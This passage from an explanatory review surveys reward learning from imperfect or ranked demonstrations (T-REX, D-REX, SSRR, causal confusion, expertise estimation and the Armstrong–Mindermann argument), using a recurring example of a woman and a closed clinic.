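The results were much weaker for Ant, a four-legged robot. With the worst demonstrations, T-REX covered 4.9 units, against 1.6 for the best demonstration. With better demonstrations, the best of which covered 54.6 units, T-REX covered only 7.3, while a program trained on the real reward reached 182. The learned reward matched the real one less closely for Ant than for the other two robots, which may explain why better demonstrations helped so little.

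### Human players and human judges

Brown and colleagues also used recordings of novice human players at five games, again choosing 12 recordings per game and ranking them by the real score. T-REX beat the best novice at Q\*bert (6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). It lost at Ms Pacman (551 against 1,360) and scored 0 at Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600. Like Hero, both games involve finding a way through a maze while pursuing several aims at once.

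In real use, nobody would have the true score, so it matters how well T-REX works with a faulty ranking. In the Hopper task, Brown and colleagues swapped neighbouring recordings in the ranking and found that T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs. They then recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers read a short description of each game, watched two recordings side by side and chose the better performance or answered "Not Sure". Brown and colleagues collected six answers per pair and used the most common one, dropping pairs with a tie or a majority for "Not Sure". In the main text they give the accuracy of these rankings as 63 to 88%, but their appendix lists 58.6% for Enduro.

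With the workers' rankings, T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. The accuracy of the ranking only partly explains which ones. In Beam Rider the workers got more than a third of the pairs wrong, and T-REX still did slightly better than with the true ranking. In Hero they got 78% right, but T-REX scored next to nothing, as before. Enduro and Pong are the two games where T-REX beat the best demonstration with the true ranking but lost to it with the workers'. Brown and colleagues say the judgements for Enduro were too noisy, but in Pong the workers got 80% of the pairs right, more than in Beam Rider or Q\*bert.

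Brown and colleagues also tried ranking the robot recordings without a judge, by ordering them by when the learning program had produced them. This assumes that the program improved with practice. After learning from the worst demonstrations ranked this way, HalfCheetah travelled 51.4 units, which was no worse than with the true ranking, and Hopper travelled 10.7. The order in time was about as useful as a judge for most of the robot tasks. The next section, *Simulations where the ranking is made without a judge*, covers rankings made by adding noise to a copy of the demonstrator.

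The same assumption could hold for many recordings of people practising a task, but not for the record of the woman in the clinic example, who stops going after several wasted trips.

### Re-tests in 2025

*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) compared T-REX with a new method, using 100 demonstrations per task from partly trained programs. It reported the average of three training runs rather than the best. T-REX beat the average demonstration at balancing a pole on a cart (199 against 116), at Hopper (1,335 against 858) and at HalfCheetah (1,017 against 686). But the best Hopper demonstration scored 3,441 and the best HalfCheetah one 1,483, so T-REX beat the best demonstration only at balancing the pole. It failed with a two-legged walking robot (20 against 891) and with a simulated moon landing (−171 against 113).

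Part of the trouble was that the network had to learn which properties of a situation matter. When Shah and colleagues gave T-REX a short list of suitable features, such as the lander's speed and angle, it scored 195 at the moon landing. But even this version scored −310 when trained on recordings of non-experts using a game controller, while the people themselves averaged 173. Shah and colleagues were promoting a rival method and did little tuning, so these results may understate how well T-REX can do. Still, most of their own variants also did worse than the people, though the best scored 193.

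In the pole experiment, the program kept the pole upright almost perfectly but moved the cart sideways far more than the demonstrators had. Someone who also cares about how far the cart moves might reject this result despite its high score.

Results are better when the learner doesn't stray far from the recordings. In *TROFI*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) used T-REX to learn a reward from ranked recordings and applied it to a fixed collection of recorded behaviour. They then trained a program on that collection without any new practice, using a rule that also pulls the program towards the recorded actions. Across 12 collections of simulated robot data, the program scored a total of 1,017, against 992 for a program trained on the real reward and 583 for one that copied the data. The 1,017 is inflated because it takes the best of four settings for how many recordings to rank in each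 collection. The total is 960 with all the recordings ranked and 963 with only 5% ranked. T-REX therefore came close to the real reward with very few rankings, but Sestini and colleagues produced the rankings from the real score and left tests with human judges to future work.

Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025), in *SPLASH!*, offer an explanation for the failures on long games. Comparing clips works for running, where every clip shows the same motion, but in Hero or Montezuma's Revenge one clip may show a player fetching something and the other a player escaping, and neither is usefully better. In games against an opponent, the rule about when clips start causes a further problem because it treats the earliest moments as the worst, so the reward can't fall below its starting value even when the player is losing. Crowley and colleagues compare whole games instead, and throw out pairs in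 which the supposedly better game had the lower score. They report that this worked much better than earlier ranking methods in a simulated game of capture the flag. Their method needs someone to define success and a score for the task, so it uses more knowledge of the goal than T-REX does.

### When a feature never varies

Even perfect rankings leave gaps, and a small example shows where. Suppose a judge ranks three drives by a learner driver, each described by its distance in kilometres and its number of crashes. The drives are (2, 1), (4, 1) and (6, 1), and the judge ranks them in that order, with the last one best. The reward for a drive is $w_d$ times the distance plus $w_c$ times the number of crashes. If $w_d$ is 0.5, the first drive has a total of $1 + w_c$ and the second has $2 + w_c$, so the probability that the judge ranks the second above the first is

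$$\frac{e^{2 + w_c}}{e^{1 + w_c} + e^{2 + w_c}} = \frac{e^2}{e^1 + e^2} \approx 0.73$$

The crash weight appears in every term, so it cancels. The same happens in the other two pairs, which have probabilities of 88% and 73%. The loss is therefore the same whether $w_c$ is −10, 0 or +10, so training doesn't push $w_c$ in any direction.

Suppose the learner has to judge a drive of 20 kilometres with nine crashes. Its total is $10 + 9w_c$, compared with $3 + w_c$ for the best drive in the ranking. The probability that a judge would rank the new drive higher is 99.9% if $w_c$ is 0 and 0.01% if $w_c$ is −2, and both values fit the ranking equally well. Many training procedures shrink weights that don't help to fit the data, so $w_c$ would end up near 0 and the learner would aim for long drives, however many crashes they had. More drives with one crash each would make the learner surer about distance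 but wouldn't help it estimate $w_c$.

A constraint can hold a feature constant in this way. If the clinic is shut on every day the woman ranks, none of those days includes clinic treatment, so the weight on treatment cancels in every pair. A neural network without a list of features has the same gap, because it never trains on a situation in which the clinic is open, so its reward there is a guess.

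This mistake differs from the one in the first section, where the learner wrongly counted the clinic among her options. Here a judge chooses between two recordings, and the learner knows both, so it does not have to guess what the options were. The constraint still causes a mistake because it determined which days there were to record.

The other weights can then make matters worse. Suppose the woman ranks days when she walked to the closed clinic and back below days when she stayed at home, and used the same remedy every day. Walking correctly gets a negative weight, because the walk tired her for nothing. The clinic has no weight to offset this, so a planner using this reward would advise her to stay at home on the day the clinic opened.

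The learner can bridge the gap only through a feature that did vary, such as the remedies' chance of a cure. Even then, it would miss anything only the clinic offers, such as a nurse she trusts.

### When features vary together

A feature can also mislead the learner if it changes in step with the one that matters. Suppose the three drives are instead (2, 3), (4, 2) and (6, 1), so that the longer drives also have fewer crashes. A reward with 0.5 for distance and 0 for crashes gives a 73% probability that the second drive ranks above the first. So does a reward with 0 for distance and −1 for crashes, and the two rewards also agree on the other pairs. But for the drive of 20 kilometres and nine crashes, the first reward gives a total of 10, against 3 for the best demonstration, while the second gives −9, against −1. A learner that credits the wrong feature ranks all the demonstrations correctly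 but may badly misjudge a new drive.

Researchers call this causal confusion. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied it in simulated tasks with known real rewards, including reaching a target with a robot arm, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they trained an expert program and recorded it with varying amounts of random action mixed in. With 324 recordings they had 52,326 pairs, which they ranked by the real reward. They then trained a reward network with the same formula as T-REX, but on whole recordings, and trained a program to maximise the learned reward.

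| Task | New pairs that the learned reward ranked correctly | Success rate, trained on learned reward | Success rate, trained on real reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The programs failed even though the learned rewards were good at ranking recordings that were not in their training data. Each learned reward gave a higher total to the failing program's behaviour than to that of the program trained on the real reward (277 versus 124 in the feeding task), so the failures were not due to poor training of the programs.

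In nearly all the feeding robot's recordings, the spoon approached the person's mouth from the front, so a higher position along one axis went with a better result. The network learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. The two were nearly the same in the recordings, but the trained program moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In the reaching task, faster rotation of the arm was slightly correlated with higher reward, and the program folded its arm and spun at speeds that never occurred in the recordings. A program that maximises a learned reward moves towards situations where that reward is high, including some where the reward is wrong.

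Tien and colleagues then removed features that had nothing to do with the real reward, such as the arm's rotation speed. This improved the reaching program a lot. It didn't help with feeding, where the misleading feature was the spoon's position, which does matter to the real reward. Scratching improved greatly only when they gave the network a ready-made signal for whether the robot had scratched the itch. They also collected new comparisons from the program's own attempts and retrained the reward on them over 50 rounds, but the program still did poorly.

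Their result on faulty judgements is less encouraging than the one for Hopper. A simulated judge who followed the Bradley-Terry formula, and so sometimes chose the worse recording, got only about 3% of pairs wrong. The learned reward still ranked new pairs well, but the programs trained on it did much worse. The tasks may explain the difference. Tien and colleagues point out that the real reward for HalfCheetah depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network could observe directly. With enough comparisons, they learned a reasonable reward for it too. The robot tasks on which T-REX did best may therefore have been among those with the easiest rewards to infer.

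In one experiment that bears directly on constraints, they hid everything about the food from the feeding robot's reward network, which could still see the spoon. The success rate fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A program trained on the real reward, with the same limited view, succeeded 99% of the time. The limited view therefore contained enough information to act well, but not enough to explain the judge's ranking. A record of the woman's days that leaves out whether the clinic was open is similarly incomplete, because it doesn't show why a walk was sometimes worthless.

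### Asking for the reason

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, try to add information that rankings leave out. They had a simulated robot arm handle the larger of two cubes, one red and one blue. In training for a given task, the larger cube was always the same colour, and in the test they swapped the colours. A plain Bradley-Terry reward for picking up the larger cube ranked 98% of pairs correctly before the swap and 54% after it, hardly better than chance. When the network worked from camera images, its accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, so it mostly preferred the cube in the training colour, which was now the smaller one. The drop varied by task, and for pushing the cube without camera images, accuracy only fell from 100% to 99%.

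Their method adds a sentence to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger", and a language model turns that sentence into a direction in the network's internal representation. The method then splits each recording's representation into the part along that direction and the rest, and trains the network to explain the judge's choice using only the first part. With two tasks trained together, accuracy on the swapped picking task rose to 82%, compared with 60% for ordinary training on both tasks. When only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons, accuracy was still 78%. Adding more comparisons without reasons barely helped, as one would expect if they all have the same ambiguity. All the comparisons and reasons were synthetic, and Hwang and colleagues warn that people's reasons may be noisy or costly to collect.

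Ties may also help. Work on language models has met a similar problem: rewards learned from people's preferences often favour longer answers even when they are no more helpful. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) adds pairs that are equally good, chosen for their influence on how much the model relies on misleading features. In the driving example, if a judge really considers two drives of equal distance equally good despite different numbers of crashes, the tie shows that crashes don't matter to that judge. T-REX dropped the pairs on which the workers' votes tied. That was sensible if the ties came from confusion, but some of them may have contained this kind of information.

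*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) criticizes T-REX's basic design for relying on experts to rank the demonstrations. It also objects that T-REX fixes the reward before the program starts to practise, so the program can reach situations that the demonstrations never covered.

Reasons and ties can separate features that varied together, but only when the important feature differs between the demonstrations being compared. If the woman ranks two days when the clinic was shut, she might prefer one because the remedy was stronger or because she had walked less, but the clinic can't be her reason. She could add that she would rather have gone to the clinic, and a learner could use that, but the information would come from what she said, not from her ranking of what she did.

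## Simulations where the ranking is made without a judge

T-REX needs someone to rank the demonstrations, which takes time and is difficult when they are all about equally good. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces Disturbance-based Reward EXtrapolation (D-REX), which needs no judge. It is hard to behave better than the demonstrator but easy to behave worse, so the learner copies the demonstrator and then disturbs the copy by different amounts. If more disturbance always makes the behaviour worse, the amount of disturbance determines the ranking.

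### Ranking by noise

D-REX first trains a network on the unranked demonstrations to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation. This copy of the demonstrator usually performs about as well as the average demonstration. It then does the task many times in a simulator, and at each step it takes a random action with probability $\eta$ instead of its own choice. For each Atari game, Brown and colleagues used five values of $\eta$ between 2% and 100% and recorded 20 runs at each. For each simulated robot, they used 20 values and recorded five runs at each.

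D-REX ranks every run above all the runs that had more noise. Like T-REX, it then learns a reward from the ranking and trains a program on that reward. If a robot moves forward less as the noise increases, forward movement gets a positive weight, and if it falls more often, falling gets a negative weight. A feature that is equally common at every noise level gets little weight.

Noise alone was not quite enough for the Atari games. The learned reward often gave a little credit just for staying alive, and the program sometimes sat at the start screen collecting it. Brown and colleagues therefore added four runs per game in which the player did nothing, and ranked them last. They acknowledge that this puts some human knowledge into the reward, and that doing nothing could be the best choice in a very risky task.

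The demonstrators were partly trained programs. The last column of the table gives the score of a program rewarded with one point for every moment it survived. Brown and colleagues tested this program only on the Atari games.

| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | Plain copy | Reward for surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 2,072 | 944 | not tested |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 973 | −116 | not tested |
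| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 1,269 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 30 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 83 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | 8.6 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 1,014 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 530 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 427 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. As with T-REX, these scores are from the best of three training runs, and the Q\*bert score comes from a known loophole that gives nearly unlimited points. The last column shows that rewarding survival alone was enough to beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, so success in those games is weak evidence that D-REX learned the demonstrator's goal. Success in Enduro and Seaquest is better evidence, because a player can survive there indefinitely without scoring. The Hopper results varied widely (standard deviation 1,574), and GAIL, an established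 imitation method, did better on that task (2,700).

### When a learner can outperform its demonstrator

Brown and colleagues also prove a condition under which the learner is certain to do better than the demonstrator. It applies when the learned reward is a weighted sum of features whose weights, ignoring their signs, add up to at most 1. The learner wins if

$$J^* - J_D > d + \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}$$

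Here $J^*$ is the highest expected total reward of any policy, and $J_D$ is the demonstrator's average total, both measured by the true reward. The symbol $e$ is the learned reward's largest error in any situation, and $d$ is the largest difference between the learner's policy and the best policy in how much they collect of any one feature. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, so a reward of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

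The right-hand side is the most the learner can lose compared with the best policy. The error term has a factor of 2 because, at each step, the learned reward may be up to $e$ too low for what the best policy does and up to $e$ too high for what the learner does. If this maximum loss is smaller than the demonstrator's loss, the learner outperforms the demonstrator.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, $e$ is 0.1 and $d$ is 0.5. The right-hand side is $0.5 + 0.2/0.1 = 2.5$. If the best policy earns 8 and the demonstrator earns 5, the gap is 3 and the learner is certain to beat the demonstrator. If the demonstrator earns 7, the gap is 1 and the learner may or may not do better. A poor demonstrator is therefore easier to beat, provided that the learned reward is accurate. Nobody can check the condition without knowing the true reward, so it describes what a method needs but can't show that a particular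 learner has it.

Rankings help by making $e$ smaller. Another proof in the paper shows that each randomly chosen ranked pair would rule out about half of the remaining wrong reward functions, so seven pairs would rule out about 99% of them. Brown and colleagues concede that a learner can't collect such random pairs. D-REX makes all its pairs by adding noise to the same cloned policy, so thousands of them may test the same few features.

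### How fast performance falls

D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, prove that this can distort the reward. Take three runs with increasing noise and totals $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, and hold the first and last totals fixed. The training loss is lowest when

$$r_2 = \frac{r_1 + r_3}{2}$$

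regardless of how much noise the middle run had. Suppose $r_1$ is 4 and $r_3$ is 0. A middle run with 1% noise is almost as good as the first, so it might deserve a total of 3.9. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a probability of 52% for ranking it below the first run and 98% for ranking it above the last, or 51% for both. With a total of 2, each probability is 88%, and the probability of both is 78%. Training therefore pulls the total of a nearly perfect run down to the midpoint.

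The effect may be smaller in practice. The proof assumes each total can take any value, but a network has to compute the totals from situations that the runs share. Brown and colleagues also dropped pairs of robot runs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, which would remove the comparison between no noise and 1% noise.

To see how performance really falls, Chen and colleagues trained programs on five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks, added noise and recorded the real scores. An S-shaped curve fitted the results closely:

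$$\sigma(\eta) = \frac{c}{1 + e^{-k(\eta - x_0)}} + y_0$$

$c$, $k$, $x_0$ and $y_0$ set the curve's height, steepness, and horizontal and vertical position. On average, the curve accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the scores, compared with 81.2% for the relationship that D-REX implies.

Their own method, self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), estimates this curve without access to the real scores. It first uses AIRL, an IRL method, to learn a rough reward and a policy from the demonstrations. It then adds noise to the policy, scores the noisy runs with the rough reward and fits the S-shaped curve to those scores. It trains a new reward network so that the total reward it gives each run matches the curve's value at that run's noise level. The new network therefore learns how much worse a run is, whereas D-REX learns only that it is worse. AIRL's rough reward is unreliable for behaviour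 unlike that of the policy it was trained with, so Chen and colleagues also add noise during AIRL's training.

| Task | Best demonstration | Program trained with D-REX | Program trained with SSRR | Match with real reward, D-REX | Match, D-REX on SSRR's runs | Match, SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Hopper | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 | −0.02 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
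| Ant | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.97 |

The match is the correlation between the learned and real rewards, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relationship. SSRR did best on every task, partly because of the runs it learned from as well as its fitted curve. On Hopper, D-REX went from no correlation to a strong one when it used SSRR's noisy runs, and SSRR's correlation fell to −0.05 when it used runs from a plain copy. For the program scores, Chen and colleagues trained on whichever of five learned rewards matched the real one best, which isn't possible in a task whose real reward is unknown.

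They also taught a robot arm a topspin stroke in table tennis. A person guided the arm through five weak strokes that barely cleared the net. After learning from these, the robot returned the ball 32% faster than the person had, and the ball dropped more sharply because it had more spin. The comparison covers only successful strokes, and 75% of the robot's strokes succeeded. The person knew what a good stroke was but couldn't produce one by guiding a heavy arm, so this is a clear case of a learner inferring a goal that the demonstrator lacked the skill to achieve.

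### When noise does not make things worse

D-REX and SSRR both depend on noise doing harm. Brown and colleagues support this with measurements on their nine tasks, where performance fell almost steadily, and with a calculation. Suppose there are $n$ possible actions in each situation and only one is right. If the copy picks the right one with probability $q$, the chance of a wrong action at noise level $\eta$ is

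$$(1-q)(1-\eta) + \eta\,\frac{n-1}{n}$$

With four actions and $q$ at 0.6, the chance of a wrong action is 40% without noise, 57.5% at half noise and 75% at full noise. With $q$ at 0.1, it is 90%, 82.5% and 75%, so noise reduces errors. The chance of a wrong action rises with noise only if $q$ is greater than $1/n$, meaning the demonstrator does better than choosing at random.

Most demonstrators do better than chance overall, but the calculation assumes that $q$ is the same everywhere. A generally good driver may always take the wrong turning at one junction. Random steering would sometimes take the correct turning there, and D-REX would count that as a sign of bad driving. *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021) argues that the damage noise does depends on whether it comes at a critical moment. The paper adds that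 noisy runs cover only some kinds of bad behaviour, and it proposes degrading the copy systematically instead.

*Imitating the Imperfect* goes further and objects that in more complex tasks, performance may not fall steadily with noise at all. The paper offers no experiment on this point, and it compares its method with D-REX only in a discussion of related work. The measurements so far favour D-REX, but they come from games and running robots. Chen and colleagues also added the noise to fully trained programs, which had little to gain from a random action, so their curves are weak evidence about poor demonstrators.

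### Estimating how skilled each demonstrator is

When several people have demonstrated a task, a learner can compare them without adding any noise. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume that everyone wants the same thing but that people fall short in two ways. Their view of the reward may be biased, and their choices may be erratic. For a single choice, the probability that demonstrator $i$ picks option $a$ is proportional to

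$$\exp\big(\beta_i\,(r(a) + b_i(a))\big)$$

where $r$ is the shared reward, $b_i$ is that person's bias and $\beta_i$ is the reliability from the formula for noisy rationality. The method searches for the shared reward, the biases and the reliabilities that together make the recorded behaviour most probable. More reliable demonstrators have more influence on the shared reward.

In a simulated grid with five demonstrators, the resulting policies did 30.3% better on average than those from ordinary IRL. The researchers also combined an expert program's recordings of two Atari games with recordings of human players, whose screens had different colours and timing. Adding the human recordings raised their method's score from 768 to 910 in Space Invaders and from 8,049 to 9,336 in Q\*bert, but hardly improved the same underlying method without estimates of expertise.

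The learner can easily fail to separate reward from bias, because it could explain all the data by setting the shared reward to zero and giving each person a different bias. To discourage this, Beliaev and Pedarsani penalise large biases, but they can't guarantee that the method finds the true reward, and they examined the learned reward only in the grid. A bias everyone shares is also penalised less if the learner treats it as part of the shared reward, so the learner will tend to mistake it for something people want.

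*Imitating the Imperfect* instead models a person's expertise as the share of their recorded moves that come from the best policy. The rest come from a worse policy that all the demonstrators share. The method, LEOS-IL, trains a network to predict who made each move. Suppose Ann and Ben made the same number of moves, and 90% of Ann's are good but only 10% of Ben's are. A good move then has a 90% chance of being Ann's, and a bad one a 10% chance. Given the two shares, the method can calculate a move's quality from the network's prediction. The shares aren't given, so it starts with random ones, scores the moves, recalculates the shares from the scores and repeats.

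The same data would fit equally well if Ben were the expert and the labels "good" and "bad" were swapped, and more unlabelled behaviour wouldn't show which version is right. LEOS-IL therefore uses an expert's check of five moves to decide, though checking one move worked nearly as well in tests.

The researchers tested the method on six simulated demonstrators, which mixed moves from a well-trained program and an early version of it. When only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's moves were good, the method scored 5,932 on Ant, against 1,473 for the best rival that also used the unsorted data. An imitation method that received only the good moves scored 5,542. But these demonstrators fitted the paper's model exactly, and the researchers told the method roughly what share of all the moves was good. When they set that share at 20% instead of the true 10%, the score fell to 1,757.

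LEOS-IL finds good behaviour in data of mixed quality, whereas D-REX tries to do better than its demonstrations. The mathematics of LEOS-IL requires that some actions in the data are clearly good, and the proof that it recovers the best policy assumes that the data cover everything the learner might do.

### The clinic

Suppose the woman has given up walking to the shut clinic. On each day of an eight-day illness she can take the home remedy, rest, visit a neighbour or walk to the clinic, and her record shows the remedy every day. D-REX copies this behaviour and adds noise. When an action is chosen at random, each of the four has a one in four chance, so the average counts are easy to work out.

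| Noise | Days with the remedy | Walks to the clinic | Treatments if the clinic is shut | Treatments if the clinic is open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100% | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With the clinic shut, the learner correctly finds that taking the remedy is better than not taking it. No treatments happen at any noise level, so the weight on treatment cancels, as it did in the judge's rankings. Walking to the clinic gets a negative weight only because she no longer goes there, so such walks become more common as the noise rises.

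Opening the clinic in the simulator makes the mistake worse, because treatment then becomes more common as noise increases and the learner infers that she dislikes it. If one treatment is worth ten days of the remedy to her, the true totals rise with noise, from 8 to 15 to 22, so D-REX has the ranking exactly backwards. SSRR would probably make the same mistake, because its rough reward comes from the same record and favours behaviour like hers.

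The result is a little better if the record comes from the time when she was still trying. Reaching the clinic takes many correct turns in a row, and noise would turn the walk into wandering. Runs with less noise would therefore reach the shut door more often, and the learner would give arriving there a positive weight. A planner using this reward would send her in the right direction on the day the clinic opened. It might also send her there when everyone knew the clinic was shut, because the learner can't tell that she valued what was behind the door.

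The theorem about outperforming a demonstrator leads to the same conclusion. It allows the learner's surroundings to differ from the demonstrator's, so it could apply to a world in which the clinic is open. But $e$ is the largest error in any situation, including those that no demonstration reached. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, treatment is worth 1 and the learned reward gives it 0, then $e$ is 1. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the right-hand side is at least 20, but no policy can earn more than 10, so the condition can't hold.

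Lack of skill is different because the record still shows partial success. A robot that crawls slowly still moves forward by varying amounts, and the table-tennis strokes had some speed and spin, so the learner could find out what made them worse and do the opposite. Someone more skilled in the same position would also have done better. Nobody, however skilled, could have got treatment at the shut clinic, and the woman's record contains no weak version of treatment to improve on. The distinction is not always so clear. If an unskilled player never finds the second room of a maze, the learner can't tell what is in it either.

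Records from other people can help if some of those people could get treatment. Suppose most of the woman's neighbours live near a clinic that is open. Beliaev and Pedarsani's method would learn from them that treatment is valuable, and would recommend it to her too. But the method assumes that everyone acts in the same surroundings, so it would attribute her behaviour to a bias against the clinic. LEOS-IL would rate her as a poor demonstrator. If the clinic is shut to the whole village, neither method has any examples of treatment to learn from. Both would also misread the people in Nepal who stay away from the hospital because they believe that prayers work better, since each method assumes that everyone has the same goal and would treat a different goal as a mistake.

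## What imperfect behaviour can reveal in principle

Every learner in these simulations assumed something about its demonstrators, for example that random moves make them do worse or that they all want the same thing. To examine whether enough data could make such assumptions unnecessary, theorists have supposed that the learner already knows exactly how a person behaves in every situation, and asked what it could then infer about what the person wants.

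### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose the woman in the clinic example always takes the home remedy, and the learner wrongly believes that the clinic is open. If the learner also assumes that she chooses perfectly, it will conclude that the remedy is worth at least as much to her as the clinic. The remedy could be worth 1 and the clinic 0, or 100 and 99, or both could be worth nothing. All these rewards belong to the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function consistent with the observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards belong to this set when the demonstrator behaves optimally, and named its size as a key problem for IRL. They suggested picking the reward that most clearly separates the observed behaviour from worse behaviour. They also used a penalty that favours rewards that are zero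 in most situations, according to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an online introduction to the subject.

Picking the reward that separates behaviours most clearly is sensible when the demonstrator is an expert, but bad in the woman's case. Of all the rewards that fit her behaviour, the learner would pick one that puts the remedy as far above the clinic as possible.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because adding 10 to every reward, or doubling them all, doesn't change the order of the options. A learner can remove some of the rest by watching an optimal demonstrator in different surroundings. If the clinic were next door on some days and a long walk away on others, the days on which someone switched to the remedy would show how much more they valued the clinic. But this works only if the person always chooses well.

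### Separating wants from bad planning

People who plan badly create an ambiguity that more observation can't remove, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove. They split a person into two parts. One is a reward function $R$. The other is a planner $p$, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy and so contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. If the person's policy is $\pi$, then

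$$p(R) = \pi$$

The learner knows $\pi$ and the person's surroundings, and has to find $R$ without knowing the planner $p$. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy.

Suppose another woman goes to an open clinic whenever she is ill. She may want treatment and plan well. She may have no preferences and go anyway, which can be modelled as a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that ignores rewards. Or she may hate treatment and plan so badly that she always does the opposite of what she wants. All three explanations fit everything she does, and a learner that acted on the last one would keep her away from the clinic.

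Guessing at random does not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues, who proved that whatever policy the learner follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible. Regret is the reward someone loses by not following the best policy.

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any planner and reward that together fit the policy can also generate it, because the learner can run the planner on the reward. So no fitting pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. But the planner that ignores rewards is hardly longer than that program, since it needs only an extra instruction to disregard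 the reward, so it is among the simplest explanations.

The explanation that the woman hates treatment is also about as simple as the explanation that she wants it. Define $-p$ as the planner that takes a reward, reverses its sign and then plans as $p$ would. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

Putting a minus sign on both the reward and the planner, the model of how a person acts on their wants, leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the program. We therefore can't use Occam's razor to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

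This argument about opposites is the most convincing part of the paper. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with informal support, that the true explanation is more complicated than the useless ones. A full account of someone's planner would have to include, for example, how much the last digits of their social security number affect what they will pay for goods, and why that effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side. These examples show that the true explanation is complicated, but it could still be the shortest. Every fitting pair has to reproduce all of the person's behaviour, and if wants and biases produce that behaviour, describing them may be the shortest way to describe it. Even then, the learner would still have to choose between the true pair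 and its opposite.

People judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as sensible behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody can derive them from observation alone. Even a weak one can help. If the learner assumes that people get what they want more often than they would by acting at random, it can rule out the explanation that the woman who always goes to the clinic hates treatment. D-REX makes this kind of assumption when it treats noise as harmful.

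In the theorem, the learner knows the person's surroundings. A learner that doesn't know whether the clinic is open has a third possible explanation to consider, since the first woman may stay at home because of what she wants, how she plans or what is possible. Armstrong and Mindermann criticise economists who push revealed preference too far, arguing that failing to reach an achievable goal does not show that the person wanted to fail. Their argument applies even more strongly to the first woman, because her goal was not achievable.

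### When mistakes help

Mistakes can also help the learner, provided that it knows what kind of mistakes the person makes. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, show this with simulated people, since nobody can look up a real person's true reward function to check an inference against it. They start from the Bellman equation, the standard rule for the value $V$ of a situation $s$ to a perfect planner:

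$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big)$$

For each situation $s'$ that might follow an action $a$, the planner adds the immediate reward $r$ to the value of $s'$ discounted by $\gamma$, then multiplies the result by the probability $P$ of reaching $s'$. It sums these products for each action and chooses the action with the highest total. Changing one part of the equation produces a simulated person with one kind of bias.

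| Part of the equation that changes | Resulting bias |
|---|---|
| Choosing the highest total | Choices are noisy, as in Boltzmann rationality |
| The probabilities | The person is too optimistic or pessimistic, or misjudges how much control they have |
| The rewards | The person weighs losses differently from gains |
| Adding up rewards over time | The person cares mostly about the best moment |
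| Discounting | The person is short-sighted |

Chan and colleagues generated 20 random worlds, each with ten situations, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The learner watched a simulated person for up to 30 steps, knew exactly which bias the person had and how strong it was, and calculated the probability of each reward function. For every bias except the one about losses and gains, the learner did better with some strength of bias than with a perfectly rational person. Optimism helped most. These comparisons used the most helpful strength of each bias, and many other strengths made the inference worse, so the experiment doesn't show that biases usually help.

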